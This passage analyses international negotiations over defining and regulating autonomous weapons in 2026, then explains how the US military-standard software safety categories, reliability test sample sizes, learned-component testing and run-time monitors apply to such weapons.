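Bangladesh, Panama and Colombia preferred "group of specific targets" to "specific group of targets". Bangladesh feared that the second phrase would let people choose a category and leave the individual targets to the machine. The chair kept "specific group of targets" but addressed this fear by recording an understanding that people must have determined the group themselves, for example a particular formation. If they choose only a class of targets and the weapon decides which members to attack, the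 definition still covers the weapon. The American directive makes nearly the same distinction.

Brazil wanted the text to take account of when and in what circumstances an attack happens. Ireland supported this, because an operator's judgment about a target becomes less reliable as the weapon travels farther and searches longer. The understanding the chair read out has no time limit. A munition sent after a formation that someone saw six hours earlier could therefore fall outside the definition, even though it might have to search a large area and choose among whatever it found there.

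The exclusion also conflicts somewhat with the chair's emphasis on capability. Suppose a Ukrainian drone has one mode that follows a vehicle its pilot has marked and another that finds vehicles by itself. When the pilot marks the target, that choice suggests that the drone is excluded on that mission, but the other mode suggests that it is covered whenever anyone uses it. The chair's statement supports the second reading, but countries that wanted to protect ordinary homing weapons may not accept it.

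### Prohibit some, restrict others

A definition doesn't say which weapons are unlawful. Most states in the group favored a two-tier approach, in which a first set of rules prohibits certain autonomous weapons and a second set restricts the rest. The ICRC did much to popularize this structure in May 2021, when it made three recommendations:

1. Prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects people can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain.
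2. Prohibit autonomous weapons designed or used to target people.
3. Restrict all others by type of target, duration, area, scale and situation, and require human supervision with the ability to step in and switch them off.

The second recommendation goes furthest beyond existing law, which allows soldiers to attack enemy soldiers. The ICRC defends it in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), arguing that it is hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons wouldn't risk serious violations. The law protects wounded and surrendering soldiers, but a sensor may not recognize that a person has given up. The ICRC also warns that police forces, criminals or armed groups could use such weapons.

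Under its third recommendation, the ICRC would allow attacks only on objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. A bus may be a lawful target while it carries troops, but it regains its protection once it carries only civilians again. A munition that identifies the bus by its stored shape would not detect this change. Earlier drafts contained the ICRC's limit on targets, but the July 2026 draft did not, and the ICRC failed to have it restored.

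The adopted report keeps two tiers, but the requirements in both are modest. It includes restrictions on systems that can't comply with humanitarian law and affirms that compliance requires control and human judgment. Much of the first tier overlaps with existing law, which already forbids indiscriminate weapons. Having states agree on what that law means for autonomous weapons would still be useful, especially if the second tier were detailed.

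Some of that detail disappeared in the last week. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes to widely supported provisions. The final version no longer mentions the design and development of weapons, ethical considerations, or predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. It also refers only to humanitarian law, whereas earlier drafts referred to international law in general. This change excludes human rights law, which governs police use of force. According to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, In den Bosch said afterwards that the text still requires people to be able to understand how a weapon's use and expected effects vary with the circumstances. That requirement preserves part of the idea of predictability,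 but in weaker terms.

He removed another paragraph, which dealt partly with manufacturing, because neither "shall" nor "should" was suitable. Some states rejected "shall" because it belongs in treaties, and "should" might have weakened duties that states already have. According to the United Nations transcript of September 3, he left the matter for possible future negotiations.

### China's five characteristics

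China also divides autonomous weapons into two groups, but its "unacceptable" group is much smaller than the ICRC's. In a working paper of 2022, China gave such weapons five basic characteristics:

1. *Lethality*: the weapon carries enough force to kill.
2. *Autonomy*: no human intervenes or has control at any point in the task.
3. *Impossibility of termination*: nobody can stop the weapon once it has started.
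4. *Indiscriminate effect*: it kills and injures regardless of conditions, circumstances and targets.
5. *Evolution*: it learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what people expected.

China describes acceptable weapons as ones that people can always control and suspend. Its list of five characteristics of unacceptable weapons is usually read as requiring all five, though this isn't explicit. On that reading, the prohibition would cover almost nothing that a competent army would want. An anti-personnel mine arguably has the first four characteristics but wouldn't be covered because it doesn't learn. If any one characteristic were enough, the list would prohibit most weapons, since most can kill.

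The five characteristics are still useful when considered separately. The second and third describe the human's role, the fourth describes the result of poor recognition or loose operating limits, and the fifth describes complexity. China combined these separate dimensions into one very demanding test, which was a mistake or perhaps intentional.

### What a broad or narrow definition would cover

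The following table applies three definitions to weapons from earlier sections. The first is the 2026 text. The second is a hypothetical version limited to weapons designed to kill people, similar to the purpose-based proposals that the group rejected. The third requires all five of China's characteristics. The entries are interpretations of the wording, not official rulings.

| Weapon | 2026 text | Designed to kill people | All five Chinese characteristics |
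|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-personnel mine | Unclear, since a pressure switch barely identifies anything | Unclear, for the same reason | Left out, because it doesn't learn |
| Phalanx, firing by itself | Covered | Left out, because it is built to stop missiles | Left out, because the crew can stop it |
| Harpy (original) | Covered | Probably left out, because it is built to destroy radars | Left out, because it seeks only radars and doesn't learn |
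| Homing missile fired at a chosen aircraft | Left out | Left out | Left out |
| Drone that can only follow a marked target | Left out | Left out | Left out |
| Hypothetical munition that learns to hunt new kinds of people and can't be stopped | Covered | Covered | Covered if it attacks regardless of conditions |

The 2026 text is the only one of the three that clearly covers autonomous weapons now in service, but being covered doesn't mean they would be banned. A navy could keep the Phalanx under a treaty with this definition if its crews met the rules on control. Campaigners and many delegations therefore wanted a broad definition, with the serious restrictions elsewhere in the text. Governments with large arsenals have some reason to be wary, because once a weapon is covered, later negotiators can tighten the rules on it without reopening the definition.

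A narrow definition would make a strict ban easier to accept, but the weapons it left out would be subject only to existing law, which leaves unsettled when someone has to verify the target. Even the 2026 definition leaves out software that recommends targets to officers, although the ordinary rules on precautions still apply to officers who act on its recommendations.

### American and Russian objections

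The United States and Russia say existing law is sufficient. Russia told the preparatory meeting in September 2026 that it saw no convincing argument for additional restrictions. In its view, autonomous weapons can reduce harm to civilians, and each state should decide for itself how to exercise human control. India warned against stigmatizing new technology and against rules that would impede legitimate research.

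The United States was less blunt. It praised the definition and the paragraphs on human judgment, but wanted several more years to work out how existing rules apply and when states should review modified weapons. It also suggested small groups on technical and legal subjects, and voluntary exchanges about national practice. France named similar gaps, including how far a weapon may change its own mission parameters, but was willing to fill them while negotiating a new instrument.

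The law already covers these weapons, but it isn't clear enough to settle whether people must complete their legal assessment before activation, a point on which Sari and the ICRC disagree. States could answer that question in agreed guidance, so the disagreement doesn't prove that they need a treaty. The case for a treaty is stronger for rules that go beyond existing law, such as a ban on targeting people, because guidance on the law can't add a prohibition. Supporters of new rules also worry about gaps in accountability, since humanitarian law places duties on states and people, not machines, according to a Reuters report in ThePrint.

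Consensus rules give objectors a great deal of power. In *Lowest Common Denominator*, Geith (2026) used a new dataset and text analysis to study the bargaining, and found that several great powers have consistently opposed new regulation. Weaker states have responded by forming coalitions. According to Geith, the opposition and the coalitions together hinder the exchange of concessions that consensus rules are supposed to encourage.

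### The review conference of November 2026

The convention's Seventh Review Conference ended early on Saturday, November 21, after five days in Geneva. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed formal negotiations on a legally binding instrument. Khaama Press, citing Reuters, reports that about 100 countries supported binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the approach. The proposal failed for lack of consensus.

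The conference instead gave the expert group a new mandate for 2027 and 2028. The group is to develop an instrument on how humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons and how states should implement it, along with other possible measures. A News reports that in 2028 the group will recommend a legal form for the instrument. The instrument could become a binding protocol to the convention, a political declaration or something in between.

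Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the mandate a significant achievement and said that a binding instrument was still possible. The ICRC called the conference a missed opportunity. Both descriptions are fair. The group's previous mandate was only to formulate elements of an instrument, whereas the new one is to develop the instrument itself. But the two-year schedule is close to what the United States asked for, and any member can still block a binding text in 2028. The mandate's focus on applying existing law may also help governments that oppose new prohibitions, such as the ICRC's proposed ban on anti-personnel systems.

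Supporters of a treaty could take the matter to the UN General Assembly, where no single country has a veto. In October 2026, 163 states backed a resolution in one of its committees calling for negotiations on an instrument. A treaty made outside the convention could be stricter and might come sooner, but the countries that build the most advanced weapons could stay out. The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines was negotiated this way, after the convention had produced only partial restrictions. More than 160 countries have joined it, but the United States, Russia and China have not.

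## Safety and testing requirements that turn on the category

Engineers have to show that a weapon is unlikely to kill the wrong people by accident before it is fielded. American engineers do this under MIL-STD-882E, the Pentagon's system-safety standard, which includes a scale of software autonomy. The scale resembles the levels described earlier, but engineers apply it to each software function separately, and the result determines how much analysis and testing that function needs.

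The base text is the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012). The current edition includes Change 1 of September 27, 2023, and GlobalSpec's catalog entry, *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), still listed it as active in June 2026. Change 1 added material on harm to civilians, as DeLuca and Vega (2024) explain in the Pentagon briefing *MIL-STD-882E*. They also report that a working group had identified 62 gaps in the standard and might recommend a new edition.

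### Five categories of software control

Safety engineers usually rate a hazard by how severe an accident would be and how likely it is. For a motor or a valve, they can estimate the likelihood from past failures. Programmers usually write software for one particular system, so it has no such record. The standard therefore replaces likelihood with the software's degree of control over the hardware.

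| Category | Name | What the software does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Autonomous | Controls hazardous hardware, and nobody and nothing else can detect a fault and step in to prevent an accident |
| 2 | Semi-autonomous | Controls hazardous hardware but leaves time for independent safety mechanisms to step in, or displays information on which an operator must act at once |
| 3 | Redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that someone or something else must complete, or supplies information for critical decisions, with independent backups for every hazardous condition |
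| 4 | Influential | Supplies information for decisions, but the operator doesn't have to act on it to avoid an accident |
| 5 | No safety impact | Neither controls hazardous hardware nor supplies safety information |

Engineers then cross the category with the severity of the worst accident the function could cause. An accident is *catastrophic* if it could kill or permanently disable someone, or cost $10 million or more. It is *critical* if it could cause a permanent partial disability, put at least three people in the hospital or cost at least $1 million. *Marginal* and *negligible* accidents cause lesser injuries and losses. The result is a number called the software criticality index:

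| Control category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The index sets the minimum safety work a program must do. Index 5 requires no further safety work once safety engineers have confirmed the rating. Index 4 requires tests aimed specifically at safety. At index 3, those tests must be in-depth, and engineers must also analyze the software's requirements and architecture. Index 2 adds analysis of the detailed design, and index 1 adds analysis of the code.

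A program manager can choose not to fund this work, but must then record the software's contribution to risk as high for index 1, serious for index 2, medium for index 3 or low for index 4, and prepare a formal assessment so that the responsible official can accept the risk. *Software Safety Demonstration and Idemnification*, a 2015 critique, contends that the standard confuses two technical meanings of "risk". This matters when work is skipped, because an index 1 function with unfinished analysis counts as "high risk" even though nobody has estimated its chance of causing an accident. The rule is a sensible incentive, since not knowing how hazardous software will behave is a reason for caution, but this "high" doesn't mean the same as a "high" based on failure data.

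### One release function, with and without an interlock

Suppose an uncrewed aircraft carries a missile, and one software function sends the command to release it. A release at the wrong moment, for example over friendly troops, could kill people, so the severity of this accident is catastrophic.

In the simplest design, the software's command goes straight to the release mechanism. A mistaken command releases the missile before anyone can react, which puts the function in category 1. Engineers can add an interlock, a separate circuit with its own position sensor that stays open unless the aircraft is inside an approved firing area. A mistaken command outside the area then no longer releases the missile, and the function moves to category 2. The last column shows a more elaborate design, in which an operator must also close a switch and every hazardous condition has independent backups.

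| | No interlock | Independent interlock | Interlock, operator's switch and full backups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Severity | Catastrophic | Catastrophic | Catastrophic |
| Criticality index | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| What engineers must analyze | Requirements, architecture, design, code | Requirements, architecture, design, code | Requirements, architecture, design |
| In-depth safety tests | Yes | Yes | Yes |

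The interlock makes the aircraft safer but doesn't reduce the work on the release software, because the matrix gives categories 1 and 2 the same index when an accident could kill. It would reduce that work if the worst outcome were a permanent partial disability, because the index would then change from 1 to 2. Even the most elaborate design removes only the need for code analysis.

The interlock also becomes a safety-critical item, so any software in it needs its own category. It has to be independent of the release software, because if the two took position data from the same navigation computer, a single fault could both trigger the release command and close the circuit.

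### Why a supervised weapon can be in category 1

US policy on autonomous weapons and the safety standard use the same words differently. The policy classifies a weapon by who selects the target, while the standard classifies a function by whether anyone or anything can catch a fault in time. A Phalanx firing by itself is "operator-supervised" under the policy. Its firing function would probably be "autonomous" under the standard if the incoming missile were fast enough to leave the supervisor 0.3 seconds for judgment, as in the earlier calculation. It might qualify as semi-autonomous against a slower missile, but engineers have to plan for the faster one.

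A homing missile that nobody can recall is "semi-autonomous" under the policy because a pilot chose the target, yet its guidance software could be in category 1 from launch. Even a crewed fighter can have category 1 software if the pilot's stick works only through the flight-control computer, because the pilot can't take over from that computer when it fails. Conversely, a munition that chooses its own targets could have an attack function in category 2 if independent hardware had time to disarm it.

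The standard also ranks safety measures by effectiveness. Removing the hazard through design comes first, followed by design changes that reduce it, protective devices, warnings, and finally procedures and training. Engineers should avoid relying on procedures and training alone when an accident could be catastrophic or critical. A supervisor with an abort button depends largely on warnings and training, the two least effective kinds of measure.

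In a safety rule for one of its test centers, the Department of the Air Force (2026) estimates the probability of human error in safety-critical work at between 0.001 and 0.1. A main safeguard that depends on a person therefore can't lower the rated probability of an accident below "occasional", meaning likely to happen sometime in the life of an item. In the standard's risk matrix, an occasional accident that could kill is still a high risk. The rule covers test facilities, not weapons in combat, where operators are under more stress.

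Sharkey and other advocates of human control put a deliberating person at the top of their scales, while safety engineers put one near the bottom, because the two groups are guarding against different failures. A person may get tired or defer to a computer, which a switch won't do, but only the person can notice that an attack no longer makes sense.

### How many trials are enough

Testing can supply some of the failure data that new software lacks. Suppose a function works with probability R in each trial, and the trials are independent. The probability that it works n times in a row is Rⁿ. A tester who wants to show a reliability of R with confidence C needs a run of successes long enough that a system with a reliability of only R would rarely manage it:

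Rⁿ = 1 − C

n = ln(1 − C) / ln R

With a confidence of 90 percent, and rounding up, this gives:

| Reliability to show | Trials needed with no failures |
|---|---|
| 90% | 22 |
| 99% | 230 |
| 99.9% | 2,302 |
| 99.99% | 23,025 |

Adding a nine to the required reliability, for example going from 99 to 99.9 percent, multiplies the number of trials by about 10. A test plan that allows one failure needs 388 trials to show 99 percent reliability.

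"90 percent confidence" means that a weapon with a true reliability of 99 percent would complete all 230 trials without a failure only about one time in 10. Even a weapon that is 99.5 percent reliable, and so fails half as often as the requirement allows, has a 68 percent chance of failing at least once in 230 trials. A contractor who wants to be fairly sure of passing must build a weapon much more reliable than the requirement, or persuade the buyer to accept a weaker test.

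The result holds only for the conditions in the sample. If 200 of the 230 trials took place in clear weather and 30 in snow, the 30 successes in snow show a reliability of only 92.6 percent in those conditions. To show 99 percent for every combination of five kinds of weather, four kinds of terrain and three types of target, a program would need 60 × 230 = 13,800 trials. Few programs could fire that many munitions, so most of the trials have to be simulations, and someone then has to show that the simulations are realistic.

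An interlock greatly reduces the number of trials needed. Suppose the requirement is no more than one wrong release in 10,000 attempts. Testing the complete system would take 23,025 trials. Testers could instead show that the software sends a wrong command at most once in 1,000 attempts, which takes 2,302 trials, and that the interlock blocks at least nine in 10 wrong commands, which takes 22, for a total of 2,324. Confidence in both results together could be as low as 80 percent, and multiplying the two failure rates is valid only if the failures are unrelated. That assumption is doubtful when the safeguard is a person looking at the same camera feed, because smoke that causes the software to make an error may also mislead the operator.

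### What each dimension adds to a test plan

Pentagon manuals set out what testing a program must do, and guidebooks explain how to do it, according to CSIAC (2025), a Defense Department information center. The main manual on this subject, the Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), covers tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems under realistic conditions. The department's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers the earlier tests that engineers run during development, and its companion, the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), covers AI itself. The cyber testing manual that Jamison (2026) describes in *War Department Issues Cyber Developmental Test & Evaluation Manual* is newer but covers a narrower subject.

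None of these documents is organized by the dimensions of autonomy, but many of their requirements correspond to one:

| Dimension | What testers have to find out |
|---|---|
| Human's role | Can operators predict what the machine will do, notice when it misbehaves and react in time? |
| Machine complexity | Does the software still work on data its developers have never seen, and after an update? |
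| Operating limits | Does it work throughout the conditions it may meet, and what happens when it leaves them? |
| Task | What would each kind of error cause, and could an enemy provoke one? |

The two tank-hunting munitions in the section on national rules need different tests. The operator of munition A picks the tank on a screen, so testers need trials with real operators, including some in which the screen is misleading. Munition B's software picks the tank anywhere in a 20-square-kilometer area, so testers need fewer operators but far more scenes, with decoys, wrecks and civilian trucks. More generally, according to the guidebook, responsibility for safety moves from the user to the designer, developer and tester when a machine acts without human control.

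Munition A may still be hard to test well because, according to the guidebook, the Pentagon's measures of how people and autonomous machines work together are "not yet comprehensive or mature". For example, it is harder to measure whether an operator trusts the software too much than to count how often the software misidentifies a truck as a tank.

The guidebook excludes automatic systems without complex rules, such as pressure mines, as well as decision aids that don't physically act. It therefore doesn't cover software that lists targets for officers, and neither does the directive on autonomous weapons. The safety standard does cover such software, because its categories include software that only supplies information for critical decisions.

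The directive's testing rules cover semi-autonomous weapons too, and they apply again when the software changes. Each new operating state needs its own tests. A change to the table of permitted moves between states may require testers to repeat operational tests on the whole weapon. For example, an update might let a munition dive straight from searching when it previously had to track the target first. Even if the update changed only one line of code, it would remove the time in which a second look could have revealed a mistake.

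### Learned components

The manual requires four sets of data for software that learns from examples. Developers use one to train the software, another to adjust it and a third, which they share with testers, to assess the result. Independent testers then use a fourth set that the developers never see. It must not repeat any example from the other three, and it must include unfamiliar situations as well as ordinary ones. Otherwise a program could score well by picking up on incidental features of its training pictures, such as a test range that appears in every picture of a tank.

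Test images are easy to collect, but counting each one as a trial in the reliability formula can overstate the evidence. For example, 2,302 frames from one video of one tank are hardly independent, and may be worth little more than a single trial. The manual suggests measuring how different the test data is from the training data and how closely it matches the place where the system will work. These measures show more about the quality of a test than the number of images does.

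Training involves chance, so the same data can produce different software on different runs. Test results therefore apply only to the version tested, and a retrained version needs more testing. The manual also requires a plan for monitoring the system after fielding, in case conditions drift from those in the tests. This work requires skilled independent testers, and in May 2025 Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered a comprehensive reorganization of the office that wrote the manual.

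The largest gap is in the types of machine learning the manual covers. It concentrates on software that learns from labeled examples, and excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, until test procedures for them mature. The manual would therefore not cover a wingman aircraft that learned its tactics in millions of simulated fights. The directive's general requirement for rigorous testing would still apply to it, but without the manual's detailed procedures.

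The safety standard is also hard to apply to learned software. At index 1 engineers must analyze the code, but an inspector could check every line of a neural network's code without finding out whether the network will mistake a bus for a rocket launcher. *Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance*, a 2025 paper, argues more broadly that the standard gives little detail on how to reduce risks of different ratings, and proposes drawing on a safety standard for cars.

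Civil aviation shows that the problem is far from solved. Its main software standard has five levels, from A for software whose failure would be catastrophic to E for software with no effect on safety. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (2022) demonstrated that a machine-learning project could meet the requirements for level D, the second lowest. Target recognition in a weapon that fires by itself is closer to level A, because its failure can kill people.

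### Run-time monitors

Engineers can sometimes avoid proving that complex software is safe by putting simpler software in charge of it. A *run-time monitor* watches the system while it operates and steps in when the complex software is about to do something dangerous. The usual arrangement, known as the Simplex architecture, works like this:

1. The complex controller proposes a command.
2. The monitor checks whether the system is about to cross a safety boundary.
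3. If it isn't, decision logic passes the command on.
4. If it is, the logic switches to a simple backup controller that returns the system to safety.

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) illustrates run time assurance with a fighter system that prevents crashes into the ground, whose backup maneuver is to roll level and pull up. *Certified Control* (2021) describes the Boeing 777's secondary controller, which is based on the control laws of the older 747 and keeps the airliner within limits that engineers already understood.

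The boundary has to leave room for the backup to work. Suppose a drone flies at 40 m/s toward the edge of its permitted area, and its backup maneuver is a level turn at a bank angle of 45 degrees. The radius of the turn is

40² / 9.81 ≈ 163 meters

If the monitor takes half a second to react, the drone covers another 20 meters, so the monitor has to step in at least 183 meters before the edge. At 60 m/s, that distance rises to about 397 meters. Engineers can check this calculation completely, even if they can't explain why the main software was steering the drone toward the edge.

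Engineers have traditionally had to prove in advance that the backup controller is safe. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) showed that checks during operation can replace that proof. In one of their case studies, neural networks steered groups of F-16s and sometimes issued unsafe commands, but the method provably prevented collisions. That guarantee depends on how accurately the proof models the aircraft's motion.

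A monitor works as a trusted safeguard if engineers isolate it from the main software and passing its check is enough to ensure safety. Weapons can meet those conditions for position, altitude, flight time and distance from friendly forces, which can all be measured and compared with fixed limits. False GPS signals can still defeat the position check.

The lawfulness of a target is much harder to check. To decide whether a truck is military, the monitor would need recognition software about as capable as the software it supervises, and the same camouflage might fool both. Recognizing surrender and judging proportionality would be even harder. Engineers can program simpler rules instead, such as a ban on firing within 300 meters of a mapped hospital. These rules are useful, but a weapon can obey all of them and still attack an ambulance on a road.

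Weapons also don't always have a safe backup action. A munition searching for tanks can usually break off its attack without endangering anyone nearby. But if a monitor stops a naval gun from firing, an incoming missile may hit the ship. Engineers then have to weigh the danger of firing against the danger of not firing, and the right choice depends on what is flying toward the ship, which is what the main software was meant to determine.

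Monitors also fit the safety standard imperfectly. They are meant to let engineers verify a small monitor instead of a large controller. But if a monitor moves a potentially lethal function from category 1 to category 2, the function stays at index 1, and the standard matrix still requires a full analysis of the controller. With formal approval, a program can use a different matrix, which may be more useful for learned software than reading code that reveals little about how the software behaves.

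### Requirements for each function

Many engineers prefer to write requirements for each function instead of assigning one level to the whole system, much as the Defense Science Board urged in 2012. The ratings and requirements below for Munition B illustrate why. The ratings are one plausible reading of the standard, and the requirements are invented.

| Function | Category | Worst accident | Index | A requirement testers can check |
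|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognize the chosen model of tank | 1 | Death | 1 | At most one wrong match per 1,000 civilian vehicles, in clear weather, rain and dust |
| Stay inside the search box, with an independent monitor | 2 | Death | 1 | Never more than 50 meters outside, even under jamming |
| Report battery charge to the crew before launch | 4 | Loss of a munition worth under $1 million | 4 | Accurate to within 5 percent |
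| Record video for later analysis | 5 | None | 5 | None for safety |

A tester couldn't tell from an overall rating of "fully autonomous" that the recognition software needs more careful testing than the video recorder. The rating also wouldn't define a failure, and testers can't use the reliability formula until someone has decided what counts as a success.

The weakness of this approach is that programs often write bad requirements. According to the guidebook, requirements for autonomous behavior are often too broad or too narrow, incomplete, inconsistent, subjective or untestable. A program in a hurry could set easy targets for every function and meet them all. A fixed minimum of work for each category is harder to negotiate away, which is a good reason to keep the standard's five categories. They are levels too, but they describe the control one function has, and engineers combine them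 with severity only to decide how much work to do.

Setting requirements for each function separately can also miss problems that arise when functions interact. Suppose munition B saves power late in its flight by recording fewer images per second. The power-saving function meets its requirement, and the recognition software passed its tests at the full rate, but the software makes more mistakes at the lower rate in the last few minutes of the search. The manual therefore requires tests of the AI as part of the complete system. The safety standard likewise calls for engineers to review the control categories when they connect old software to a larger system.

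The guidebook's methods include "task-based certification", which suits this approach. If the navy had test results for the loitering munition described in the section on international law, a certificate could cover only its use at sea. The army would still have to produce test results for its use in the town.
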